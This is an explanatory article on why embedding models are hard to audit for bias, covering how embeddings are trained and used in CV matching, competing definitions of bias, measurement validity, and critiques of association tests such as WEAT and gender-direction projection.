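# Why embedding models are hard to audit for bias, and what limited testing leaves unverified

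## How embedding models work and what an audit of one involves

An embedding model turns an input, such as a sentence, a CV or a photograph, into a fixed-length list of numbers. This list is a vector, and it is called the input's embedding. The model is trained to give inputs with similar meanings similar vectors, so software can compare two texts by arithmetic, without hand-written rules about synonyms. Search engines use embeddings to find pages that answer a question even when they word it differently. Recruitment software uses them to match CVs to vacancies, and many chatbots use them to fetch relevant documents before composing an answer, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation.

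Embeddings are convenient, but they make the software harder to check. A person can read a list of synonyms and object to an entry, but can't tell by reading an embedding's 3,072 decimals whether any of them is objectionable.

### From two vectors to a score

The arithmetic is simple. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), begins with vectors made by counting how often the words "pie", "data" and "computer" appear near another word in a large body of text, in this case Wikipedia. "Cherry" gets the vector (442, 8, 2), "digital" gets (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" gets (5, 3982, 3325).

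The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To compute it, multiply the two vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the length of each vector, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squares. For "cherry" and "information":

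- Sum of products: 442 × 5 + 8 × 3982 + 2 × 3325 = 40,716
- Length of "cherry": √(442² + 8² + 2²) ≈ 442.1
- Length of "information": √(5² + 3982² + 3325²) ≈ 5,187.7
- Cosine similarity: 40,716 ÷ (442.1 × 5,187.7) ≈ 0.018

The same steps for "digital" and "information" give 0.996. Without dividing by the lengths, common words would look similar to almost any other word because their counts are large everywhere.

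Each number in these vectors has a plain meaning. The third, for example, counts how often the word occurs near "computer". If a similarity looks wrong, you can check the counts to find out why. You can't do this with learned embeddings, because their individual numbers have no plain meaning.

### How training produces the numbers

Word2vec (2013), an early and influential method, replaces the counts with short vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. A program gives each word a random vector, then adjusts the vectors as it works through a body of text. When it reaches "apricot jam", it moves the vectors for "apricot" and "jam" slightly closer together, and moves the vector for "apricot" away from those of a few randomly chosen words, such as "Tolstoy". After enough text, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. Jurafsky and Martin note that the resulting dimensions "don't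 have a clear interpretation". Word2vec also gives each word only one vector, so "mouse" has the same vector in a pest-control leaflet and a computer manual.

Current embedding models embed whole texts. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li et al., 2026) describes how Google's model of the same name does this. The software splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, computes a vector for each token that depends on all the other tokens. The model averages these vectors and passes the average through a final learned step, which yields 3,072 numbers. The output is this length for both a four-word query and a two-page CV. Because the model averages the vectors, every token in a CV contributes to the result, including the candidate's name.

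The training method is contrastive: it pulls matching pairs together and pushes everything else apart. Each training example is a pair that belongs together, say a question and a passage that answers it, and the other passages in the same batch serve as wrong answers. Suppose a question has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its own passage, and 0.6 and 0.3 with two others. The training program divides each similarity by a small constant (take 0.1), raises *e* to that power, and works out what share of the total the right passage holds:

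e⁸ ÷ (e⁸ + e⁶ + e³) ≈ 2,981 ÷ 3,404 ≈ 0.88

The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that share, here about 0.13. If the first wrong passage had also scored 0.8, the share would have dropped to about a half and the loss would have risen to 0.70. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss. This pushes down the scores of wrong passages, and the highest-scoring ones get the strongest push. In this example, the wrong passage at 0.6 is pushed about twenty times as hard as the one at 0.3.

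Which texts the model treats as similar therefore depends heavily on who or what supplied the pairs. The training data for the first version of EmbeddingGemma, a smaller Google model, included billions of titles and body texts from websites (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025, *EmbeddingGemma*). In *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, trained that model further on job descriptions paired with the CVs of people who had progressed in the hiring process. They acknowledge that progress is a noisy sign of fit, since it also depends on whether candidates turn up and what clients prefer. The training pairs therefore reflect whatever influenced those past outcomes, as well as candidates' skills.

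Engineers choose a good deal in all this: the size of the network, the training pairs, the formula for the loss. They do not choose what the 1,840th number stands for, and the formula gives them no occasion to. It depends on the vectors only through their similarities. Rotate all the vectors together by the same angle and each individual number changes, yet every cosine stays put and so does the loss. Training thus settles how texts lie relative to one another and leaves the meaning of any single number open. (There is a small complication. Many current models also train the opening stretch of the vector to work by itself, so that users can cut it short and save storage. That makes the early numbers carry more of the load, but still assigns none of them a meaning.)

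### From vectors to a shortlist

A company with five CVs on file wants to fill a post, so it searches them for "payroll administrator, three years' experience, month-end reporting". The software computed and stored a vector for each CV when it arrived. Now it embeds the query, computes the cosine similarity between the query's vector and each stored vector, and sorts the CVs by score. Ranking documents by how close their vectors are to the query's vector is called dense retrieval. The scores below are made up, but the procedure is real.

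| CV | Main experience | Similarity to the query | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six years running payroll for a hotel group | 0.79 | 1 |
| B | Four years as a hospital payroll clerk | 0.74 | 2 |
| C | Five years as a bookkeeper, including payroll | 0.73 | 3 |
| D | Two years as a personnel assistant | 0.66 | 4 |
| E | Eight years as a forklift driver | 0.41 | 5 |

Suppose the recruiter phones the top two. If something in B's CV lowers its score by 0.02, C gets the call instead of B. If something raises E's score by 0.15, the recruiter still phones the same two people. You can infer little about the consequences of a score change from its size until you know how close the neighbouring scores are.

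In practice, match scores can be very close. Yashwant and colleagues found that after the extra training at ManpowerGroup, 81.7% of 9,849 job–candidate pairs had scores between 70 and 80 out of 100. Those pairs come from many different jobs, so the figure does not give the gaps within any one ranking, but it suggests they are small.

A score also has no fixed meaning from one model to the next. The extra training raised the average match score from 52.7 to 73.5. As a separate check, the team had a language model, GPT-4.1, grade each pairing for practical fit, with no information about which embedding model had produced it. The share of candidates it graded above 60 barely changed, from 88.1% to 88.6%. An older model that the company meant to replace had a higher average match score than the new one had before its extra training (59.3 against 52.7), but did worse in the independent grading.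 If an auditor reports that a name lowers a score by 0.02, that figure can't, on its own, be compared with a result from another model.

Storing vectors in advance also means that the model never processes the query and the CV together. Any effect that a name or a gap in employment has on a CV's vector is present before a vacancy arrives, and the system uses the same vector for every vacancy. The effect on the ranking can still differ from job to job, because the system compares that vector with a different query vector each time.

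Working systems combine the embedding model with other components. ManpowerGroup's system uses a language model to rewrite jobs and CVs in a standard English format, leaves out candidates who live too far away, merges the vector ranking with one from keyword search, and applies rules about availability and certificates. *Synapse* (2026), a paper on CV matching, notes that closeness between vectors can fail to enforce a hard requirement, such as a certificate the job demands, which is a good reason for such rules. Whether a shortlist is fair or unfair therefore doesn't show whether the embedding model is biased, because the other components also affect the result.

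### Two current models

Google put Gemini Embedding 2 into public preview in March 2026. The model accepts text, images, video, audio and documents, and places them all in one space, so a typed description can retrieve a photograph. The announcement, *Gemini Embedding 2* (Choi and Duerig, 2026), lists search, retrieval-augmented generation, sentiment analysis and data clustering among the model's uses. Customers send an input through Google's online services and get back a vector of 3,072 numbers, or fewer if they ask for a shorter one.

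Google released EmbeddingGemma 2, an open-weight model, in October 2026. Anyone can download its 744 million weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it offline on an ordinary computer. It produces vectors of 768 numbers. It learned partly by imitating a larger model, Gemini Embedding 2. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a training term that pulls the model's vectors towards those the larger model produces for the same inputs. An odd association that an auditor finds in the smaller model may therefore come from the larger one, whose weights the auditor does not have.

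Cohere, a Canadian AI company, released *Embed 5* at the end of September 2026, and Microsoft followed in November with a model that Modi (2026) presents in *Simplify AI retrieval with embedding generation using Microsoft-Embedding-1*. As newer models come out, a published audit can easily cover a model that its users have since replaced.

### The vocabulary of an audit

An audit is a systematic examination of a model, by its maker or an outsider, to answer a stated question. The question needs to specify what to vary and what to record, so "Is this model biased?" is too vague. An auditor could instead ask whether changing the name at the top of a CV changes which candidates rank in the top two.

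What auditors can do depends on their access. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal computations, so they can also follow an input through the network, or change part of the network and observe the effect. Black-box auditors of embedding models may see different outputs. A paying customer of Gemini Embedding 2 receives the whole vector, while a job applicant testing a recruitment site sees at best a ranking, and more likely an invitation or a rejection.

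An effect size, a term that comes up in nearly every audit, expresses how big a difference is relative to the spread of the data. Suppose CVs from one group score 0.02 lower on average than comparable CVs from another. If scores within each group typically vary by 0.04 (their standard deviation), the effect size is 0.5, meaning the gap is half the typical variation. If they vary by 0.10, the effect size is 0.2, and the same gap is much harder to distinguish from other differences between CVs. Effect sizes partly solve the problem of scores meaning different things in different models, but they don't show whether anyone's place on a shortlist changed.

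A confidence interval shows how far a result might be off because the auditor tested only a sample. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repeated samples. If the gap is again 0.02 and scores vary by 0.04, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.03 with 100 CVs in each group. With ten in each, it runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.06, so the data are consistent with a gap three times as large, no gap, or a gap in the other direction. The effect size is 0.5 in both cases, but the smaller sample gives the auditor weaker evidence for it.

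The ManpowerGroup study shows how much results can vary in small samples. Yashwant and colleagues measured how often their final model ranked a suitable candidate first. It did so for 92% of the jobs in one set of 12 and 56% of the jobs in another set of 18. The standard 95% intervals for these results, about 65% to 98% and about 34% to 75%, overlap, and the team rightly treats the difference as noise. If the first set had consisted of jobs held mostly by men and the second of jobs held mostly by women, the same percentages would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

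## What "bias" can mean for an embedding model

Researchers use the word "bias" for different behaviours. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveys 146 papers on bias in language software, 54 of them about embeddings, and identifies three behaviours that such papers call "racial bias". In the first, the vectors for names common among African Americans lie closer to unpleasant words than those for European American names do. In the second, software that rates the emotion in a sentence changes its rating when the name changes. In the third, a filter for offensive comments gives worse scores to tweets in African-American English. A model could behave in any one of these ways without the others. The first two behaviours concern people the text mentions, while the third concerns the people who write it.

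Researchers still often leave "bias" undefined. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from the previous ten years and found that 155 gave no working definition.

### Four definitions

Stereotyped association is a property of the vectors. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) defines it as the difference between how strongly a concept is associated with each of several groups and how strongly it would be associated with them without bias. For word vectors, this strength is usually measured by cosine similarity. An auditor compares the similarity of "nurse" and "woman" with that of "nurse" and "man", generally using a list of words for each group. Association scores differ in how they combine these similarities.

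A changed score after a swap is a property of whole texts. Take a text x and make a copy x′ in which only a group word differs. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call a model f fair in this sense if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text and every permitted swap, where ε is a tolerance the auditor chooses. Their example is a filter that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. For an embedding model, f(x) could be the similarity between a CV and a fixed job description.

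Unequal results are a property of the finished application, so an auditor measures them by picking an outcome, such as the share of qualified candidates who reach the shortlist, and comparing it across groups. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) did this for software that guesses a person's occupation from an online biography. It compared how often the software correctly recognised women and men in each occupation, and found that the gaps followed the existing gender imbalances in those occupations.

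Systematic distortion means that scores depend on something irrelevant to the task, even if nobody's identity is involved. One example is position bias, which *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (Schuhmacher, Michail et al., 2026) defines exactly for a document made of several articles. Let σᵢ be the cosine similarity between the vector of the whole document and the vector of the article in position i embedded alone. The model is fair if, for every set of articles, σ₁ = σ₂ = … = σₙ when each is averaged over all orderings of those articles. Ghosh and Wilson left position bias out of their review because it isn't about human identity.

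A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose that changing "Mr" to "Ms" never changes a score, but qualified women mention part-time work more often, and the model places CVs that mention it further from the vacancy. The system passes the swap test, yet it might shortlist 60 of 100 qualified men and only 40 of 100 qualified women. Another system might fail the swap test because "Ms" lowers every woman's score by 0.01, without changing who is shortlisted, because the gaps between scores at the cut-off are larger than that.

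### Cases where the definitions disagree

| Behaviour | Stereotyped association | Changed score after a swap | Unequal results | Systematic distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nurse" lies closer to "woman" than to "man" | Biased against an even split; perhaps not against the workforce | Unknown without tests on whole texts | Unknown without data on applicants | Does not apply |
| For the query "scholarships for women", a page scores lower once "women" becomes "men" | Does not apply | Biased, unless the auditor excludes this swap | Not biased, if women and men each find the awards open to them | Does not apply |
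| An Italian name raises a CV's score for a job that requires Italian | Biased, if names and languages should be unconnected | Biased, if the auditor permits the swap | Biased, if equally fluent applicants with other names lose places | Biased, if the name should not count at all |

A model might link "nurse" with "woman" simply because most nurses are women and its training text reflects that. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues tested this in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Women's share of each occupation, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 46% of the variation in how strongly the vectors linked occupations to women. Occupations split evenly between men and women showed no measurable lean toward either. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a similar pattern for 62 occupations in the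 UK, with a correlation of 0.57.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues then added online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job seemed. When the model included both the ratings and the workforce figures, only the ratings still predicted the vectors. This suggests that the vectors followed popular beliefs about jobs more closely than actual employment. But the two are hard to separate, since people presumably form those beliefs partly by noticing who does the work.

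Even knowing exactly where the association came from wouldn't settle whether it is bias. Bommasani and Liang point out that the answer depends on the reference, which could be equal association, the workforce or the model's own training data. In their test of word2vec, "nurse" came out 0.119 above an even split, or about 62% associated with women. Relative to an even split, that leans towards women. If 90% of nurses are women and the auditor uses that as the reference, the same vector leans towards men by 28 percentage points. However, percentages from the vectors aren't directly comparable with percentages of people, since "businesswoman", which is female by definition, reached only 67% on this scale. The 28-point gap therefore doesn't establish that the model understates women's share of nursing.

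The scholarship query raises a different problem, because its score should change when the group word changes. Garg, Perot and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Their example is "That's so gay", which people use as an insult, and "That's so straight", which they don't. Forcing the two scores to match could harm the group that the insult targets. The definition therefore needs a list of permitted swaps, and someone has to decide what goes on it. A model that ignored group words would pass every swap test but fail on the scholarship query.

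Names are harder still, because one name carries several kinds of information. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, note that Andrea and Nicola tend to be boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany. If "Andrea" scores differently from "Thomas", the model may be responding to gender, to nationality or to both. An Italian name is also some evidence that a person speaks Italian, but a statement of fluency on their CV is much better evidence, and a recruiter who relied on names would miss fluent speakers without Italian ones. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, found that names of places and organisations also bias similarity scores, so the bias need not involve social groups.

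Using names to sort people into groups also causes problems when an auditor measures unequal results. Gautam and colleagues cite a comparison between the self-reported identities of nearly 20,000 authors and the guesses of tools that infer race or gender from names. The tools' overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%. Those for race and ethnicity misclassified 55–75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but under 10% of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean. Names are a safer guide to how a reader would perceive somebody than to how that person identifies.

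### What a score has to be a score of

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes these difficulties in general terms. It separates a construct, the thing someone wants to know about, from its operationalisation, the procedure that produces a number for it. One of its examples is US healthcare software that chose patients for extra care. The construct was need, which the software operationalised as predicted cost. Black patients with the same needs as white patients had incurred very different costs, because they had less access to care. Black patients made up only 18% of those the software selected, and better predictions of cost would not have fixed this.

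Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish it from reliability, which is whether repeating the measurement gives a similar result. They cite a teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. A fixed embedding model returns nearly the same vector for the same text, so repeating an association test on it gives nearly the same score, but that consistency doesn't show that the score is valid.

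Validity comes in degrees, and Jacobs and Wallach break it into seven aspects, several of which bear directly on embeddings. Content validity means that the procedure matches the concept. Bommasani and Liang found that one published measure lacks it, because in the simplest case the measure adds the similarity of "scientist" and "man" to that of "scientist" and "woman", although unequal association depends on the difference between them. Discriminant validity means that the score doesn't pick up something else. With "nurse", a measure meant for prejudice may partly record employment. Predictive validity means that the score predicts related things that the auditor didn't use to compute it, such as who gets an interview. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to question language models as judges, the role GPT-4.1 played in ManpowerGroup's check on its matches.

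People also disagree about what fairness is. Suppose 50 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants are suitable for a job, and the software shortlists 80% of the suitable people and 10% of the unsuitable people in each group. The error rates are equal, but 40 of the 45 men on the shortlist are suitable (89%), compared with 16 of the 24 women (67%), so being shortlisted is weaker evidence of suitability for a woman than for a man. Jacobs and Wallach discuss the same conflict in COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the US justice system. Its critics wanted equal error rates for Black and white defendants, while its maker wanted a score to mean the same thing for both groups. An imperfect tool generally can't do both when the underlying rates differ between groups. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that such disputes are about values, and that putting them in mathematical terms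 hides the choice from the people it affects.

Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers who study bias to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. Of the papers they surveyed, 30 gave the unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit as a motive, but only four proposed a technique that addressed it. Researchers working on embeddings were especially likely to justify their work by downstream effects they hadn't measured. The survey also treats stereotyping as a harm in its own right. Hardly anyone reads an embedding model's vectors, so the case that a stereotype in them does harm is much stronger when it shows up in something people see, such as search results.

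### Whether a rough measure is still useful

One reply is that a bias measure can be useful for comparing models even if nobody agrees on which score counts as unbiased. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy still shows whether you have lost weight. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024) calls for a standard comparison of the leading models, partly because their developers test for bias on widely varying benchmarks, which gives customers little basis for comparison.

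Good historical evidence supports the reply. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues compared vectors trained separately on American text from each decade from 1910 to 1990. The relation between an occupation's score in the vectors and the share of women in it stayed very similar. A score of −0.05 corresponded to about 12% women in every decade. The average score moved towards zero from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women entered more occupations.

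The choice of measure mattered a great deal, however. Bommasani and Liang correlated seven measures with changes in the gender make-up of US occupations over the twentieth century. The correlations ranged from 0.83, for their own measure, to −0.65, for the one that adds where it should subtract. They also examined eight attempts to remove bias from word vectors. All eight lowered the score they were designed to lower, but only one reduced bias on Bommasani and Liang's measure. A score can therefore fall because engineers have optimised for it, even if the bias remains.

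A rough measure can be used to compare models if its error is the same for each, which is more plausible when one training method is applied to text from successive decades than when the models come from different companies. Even extra training of a single model can shift its scores, as it did at ManpowerGroup. A rough measure is therefore less suited to ranking competing products than to flagging a sudden change between versions of one model, which an auditor can then investigate.

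### Long documents and currencies

Two papers from the July 2026 *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics show how much easier the measurement is when the reference point is clear. Schuhmacher and colleagues built documents by joining three to six Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens each, in six languages. They put the same articles in every possible order, so that differences between positions couldn't come from the content. They then compared each document's vector with the vectors of its articles, using two models from 2024, mGTE and jina-v3. For three articles in the same language, the average similarities were:

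| Language | mGTE: first, second, third article | jina-v3: first, second, third article |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75, 0.70, 0.64 | 0.79, 0.51, 0.46 |
| Chinese | 0.81, 0.68, 0.65 | 0.83, 0.56, 0.52 |
| German | 0.94, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.86, 0.40, 0.36 |
| Hindi | 0.94, 0.45, 0.43 | 0.82, 0.46, 0.40 |

mGTE's vector for a German document is close to that of its opening article and much further from those of the rest. Language also matters. When two English articles followed a German one, the document's similarities to the three articles were 0.72, 0.69 and 0.66, so the later English articles were represented almost as well as the German one. The results fit a preference for English, and in mGTE also for Chinese, better than the preference for languages with more resources described in the paper's abstract. German and Italian, which the abstract counts among those languages, fared about as badly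 as Korean and Hindi.

The team traced part of the position effect to attention, the weight the network gives each token when it computes a vector. In mGTE, early tokens got more weight. Spreading the weight evenly over blocks of the document reduced the effect without retraining, but this requires access to the model's internals. In mixed-language documents, after this change, the vector represented later English articles more strongly than the opening article in another language.

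These effects are large, but the results for longer documents rest on few independent examples. Five articles can be arranged in 120 ways, so the 1,080 five-article documents come from only nine sets of articles. The team also didn't test whether searches missed the later articles. Equal weight is a sensible reference for a newspaper page, where article order is arbitrary, but less so for a report that opens with a summary. The distortion also affects people once it reaches an application. If a search engine overlooks Korean articles, the harm falls mostly on Korean readers and writers.

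In *Uncovering Currency Bias and Syntax Gap in Text Embedding Models*, Sudevan, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in three ways, each corresponding to a different meaning of bias. They found that the models failed to align a currency's name, symbol and abbreviation, which is a systematic distortion because "Indian rupee", "₹" and "INR" mean the same thing. The models also linked certain currencies disproportionately to narratives of risk or poverty, which is a stereotyped association involving countries instead of social groups. Finally, swapping currencies could flip a prediction of sentiment or borrower default, which is a changed score after a swap.

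The reference point is much less obvious for the default predictions than for the spelling of "rupee". Changing a debt of 50,000 dollars to 50,000 yen makes it far smaller, so a good model should respond. To isolate bias, an auditor would have to convert the amount along with the currency, and even then the model might handle the new number badly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng et al., 2026) tested 13 widely used embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally struggled to capture numerical details. A flipped prediction could therefore come from an association with poverty, from poor handling of numbers, or from a correct response to a different sum of money. Only the first is a stereotype, and a count of flips doesn't separate it from the other two.

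## Bias scores computed from the vectors

An auditor can measure stereotyped association by computing an association score, which requires only a model and some lists of words. The method is probably popular largely because auditors don't have to build a search engine, recruit job applicants or decide who deserved an interview.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best-known of these scores, the Word Embedding Association Test, is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into paired categories. People are generally faster at pairing flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of association. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced the embedding version in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like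 biases*, replacing reaction time with cosine similarity.

The test uses four lists. Two of them, X and Y, contain the target words, for example technical jobs and caring jobs. The other two, A and B, contain attribute words, such as words for men and words for women. For each target word w, the auditor computes

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine similarity of w with the words in A − mean cosine similarity of w with the words in B

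A positive value means that w lies closer to A. Here is a small example with invented similarities:

| Target word | Mean similarity to "man", "male" | Mean similarity to "woman", "female" | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| programmer (X) | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| engineer (X) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| nurse (Y) | 0.19 | 0.32 | −0.13 |
| librarian (Y) | 0.17 | 0.21 | −0.04 |

The average of s is 0.085 for the X words and −0.085 for the Y words, a gap of 0.17. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of all four values, about 0.091, gives an effect size of about 1.87.

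The p-value comes from a permutation test. The auditor pools the target words, divides them into two equal lists in every possible way, and works out how often the gap is larger than the one for the original lists. Four words can be divided in six ways, counting which list is X and which is Y, and here none of the other five gives a larger gap. The paper's formula therefore gives p = 0. But the original division is one of the six, so a result this extreme would occur by chance one time in six, which is weak evidence. With eight words in each list there are 12,870 divisions, so finding that the original has the largest gap would be much stronger evidence.

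Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on vectors made with GloVe, a method from the same period as word2vec, from 840 billion tokens of web text. Some of their results were:

| Target lists | Attribute lists | Words per target list | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.53 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.41 |
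| Male names, female names | Career, family | 8 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male terms, female terms | 8 | 1.06 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 8 | 1.21 |

The comparison of flowers and insects acts as a check, because nearly everyone agrees that flowers are more pleasant. In a related analysis, the team measured how strongly the vectors linked 50 US occupations to women, and found a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in those occupations in 2015.

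This is good evidence that ordinary text carries human associations and that word vectors pick them up. All ten tests came out in the expected direction. The word lists came from earlier studies of people, so the team had little room to choose words that would give a striking result, although they did have to drop some names that were too rare in the web text. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) describes how researchers later came to treat this indicator of bias as a predictor of it, "via a somewhat muddy logical journey". Someone using the test to choose between two models needs the size of the score to be meaningful, which is doubtful.

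### What the effect size leaves out

Suppose the two X words each have an association value of 0.011 and the two Y words each have 0.010. The gap between the averages is 0.001. All four values lie 0.0005 from their common mean, so the standard deviation is 0.0005 and the effect size is 0.001 ÷ 0.0005 = 2. In a second model, the X words each have a value of 0.4 and the Y words each have 0.1. The gap is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the effect size is again 2, even though the gap is 300 times as large.

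Two is also the maximum, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) mention in a footnote to their first draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. A score reaches it when the words within each list all have the same value, however close together the two lists are. So a high score shows that the lists separate cleanly. It doesn't show that they lie far apart. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, as *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) does, would give about 1.73 in both examples. Published scores from short lists can therefore differ simply because of the formula.)

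Reporting the raw gap as well would help, but only for comparisons within one model, since similarity scores have no common scale.

The score is also purely relative. If young people's names have an average s of 0.10 and old people's names an average of 0.05, both groups lie closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones. The effect size could still be 1.21 or higher, and a reader could easily conclude that the model links old people with unpleasantness. Publishing the average for each list would prevent this misreading and take no extra work.

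A small p-value also doesn't mean what it would in a psychology experiment. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the "subjects" in their tests are words, not people. Shuffling the words tests whether the listed words divide unusually well, but because the auditor has only one set of vectors, it can't show how much the result would change with a different sample of text.

### Projecting words onto a gender direction

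In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) computed a gender direction from word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a direction that runs roughly from male to female, but single pairs are noisy, since "man", for example, is also a verb and an exclamation. The team therefore used ten pairs, including "woman" and "man", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". They computed the difference for each pair and extracted the direction, g, that accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences.

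The gender lean of a word is then the cosine of the angle between its vector and g. To score a whole model, the auditor picks a set N of words that ought to be neutral and averages the size of the lean, ignoring its sign:

DirectBias = (1 ÷ number of words in N) × Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1 the formula gives a plain average, and with c = 0 any lean counts as full bias. For 327 occupations and c = 1, the score was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues took to confirm that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But vectors pointing in random directions in 300 dimensions would score about 0.046 on average, which makes 0.08 less impressive.

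The team got better evidence by asking US crowdworkers whether each occupation was stereotypically male, stereotypically female or neutral. The answers had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the projections. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". A random direction wouldn't produce these results. The order of the occupations was also similar in GloVe vectors trained on web text, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

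Still, g is only a rough estimate of gender. The vectors for "male" and "female" both lay on its female side. Bolukbasi and colleagues guessed that phrases like "male nurse" might be the reason.

The projection also misses some gender bias. "Receptionist" lay much closer to "softball" than to "football", and the researchers calculated that the gender component accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". Neither word refers to gender, so the link would remain even if an auditor deleted every gendered word from the vocabulary. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) repeats a related criticism from earlier work, that projection onto the gender direction is only one way bias can show up, and that most pairs of words stay about as similar after engineers have minimised it.

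### From words to sentences

Current embedding models process whole texts, so isolated words are an unnatural input for them. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), May, Wang and colleagues adapted the association test by putting each word into several bland sentences, such as "This is Katie." and "There is love." They then applied the same arithmetic to sentence vectors instead of word vectors. They tried the test on seven models, including BERT, a Google transformer from 2018.

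The newer models' low scores are only weak evidence that they are less biased. For European American and African American names, the sentence version of the test gave an effect size of 1.07 for an older model, InferSent, and 0.05 for BERT. But on single words, BERT scored just 0.22 for flowers and insects, which was not statistically significant, and ELMo, another recent model, scored −0.03. If a test can't detect that flowers are seen as more pleasant than insects, a low score for names doesn't show that a model is unbiased. The sentence version did detect this difference in BERT, with an effect size of 0.62, so BERT's low score for names is more informative there, though still not strong evidence.

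Other results were hard to make sense of. A model that links mathematics with men and the arts with women should probably also link science with men and the arts with women. In the sentence version, BERT's p-values were 0.00001 for the mathematics test and 0.14 for the science test, while the p-values for GPT, an early OpenAI model, were 0.89 and 0.0001. Three versions of the test on names and pleasantness, each with different word lists, gave ELMo p-values of 1, 0.97 and 0.0001. May and colleagues concluded that the word lists didn't correspond to coherent concepts in these models, and that cosine similarity might be the wrong measure for the models. They also concluded that the test can detect bias but can't show that a model has none.

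The sentences may also have made some evidence look stronger than it was. One of the seven models averaged the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence. For mathematics and the arts, its p-value was 0.016 with single words and 0.00001 with sentences, although adding "this is" to a word gives an averaging model no new information about gender. The p-value probably fell because each word now appeared in several sentences, which the permutation test counted as separate pieces of evidence.

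### The choice of words

All of these scores depend on word lists that someone chose. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 such lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work, and the reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear.

Some of the lists had stereotypes built in. One for "domestic work" included "mom", and one for "ugliness" included "fat" and "overweight". A list of female words consisted of jobs such as "nanny" and "socialite", so an auditor who used it to test whether a model associates women with certain jobs would already be assuming that association. The lists of surnames for Black people and white people both contained "Harris" and "Robinson".

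The unpleasant words in Caliskan and colleagues' tests included "jail", "poverty" and "divorce". If one group is poorer or more often imprisoned than another, training on text that reports this accurately will place that group's names nearer to those words. An auditor would need to rerun the test with only words like "rotten" and "ugly" to separate contempt for a group from its circumstances.

Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by taking female word lists from several papers and measuring how close each lay to the same set of unpleasant words. The lists gave consistent results in vectors trained on reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in vectors trained on reviews of history books and biographies. The Google News vectors showed similar variation. An auditor therefore can't assume that a list that works well on one body of text will work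 well on another.

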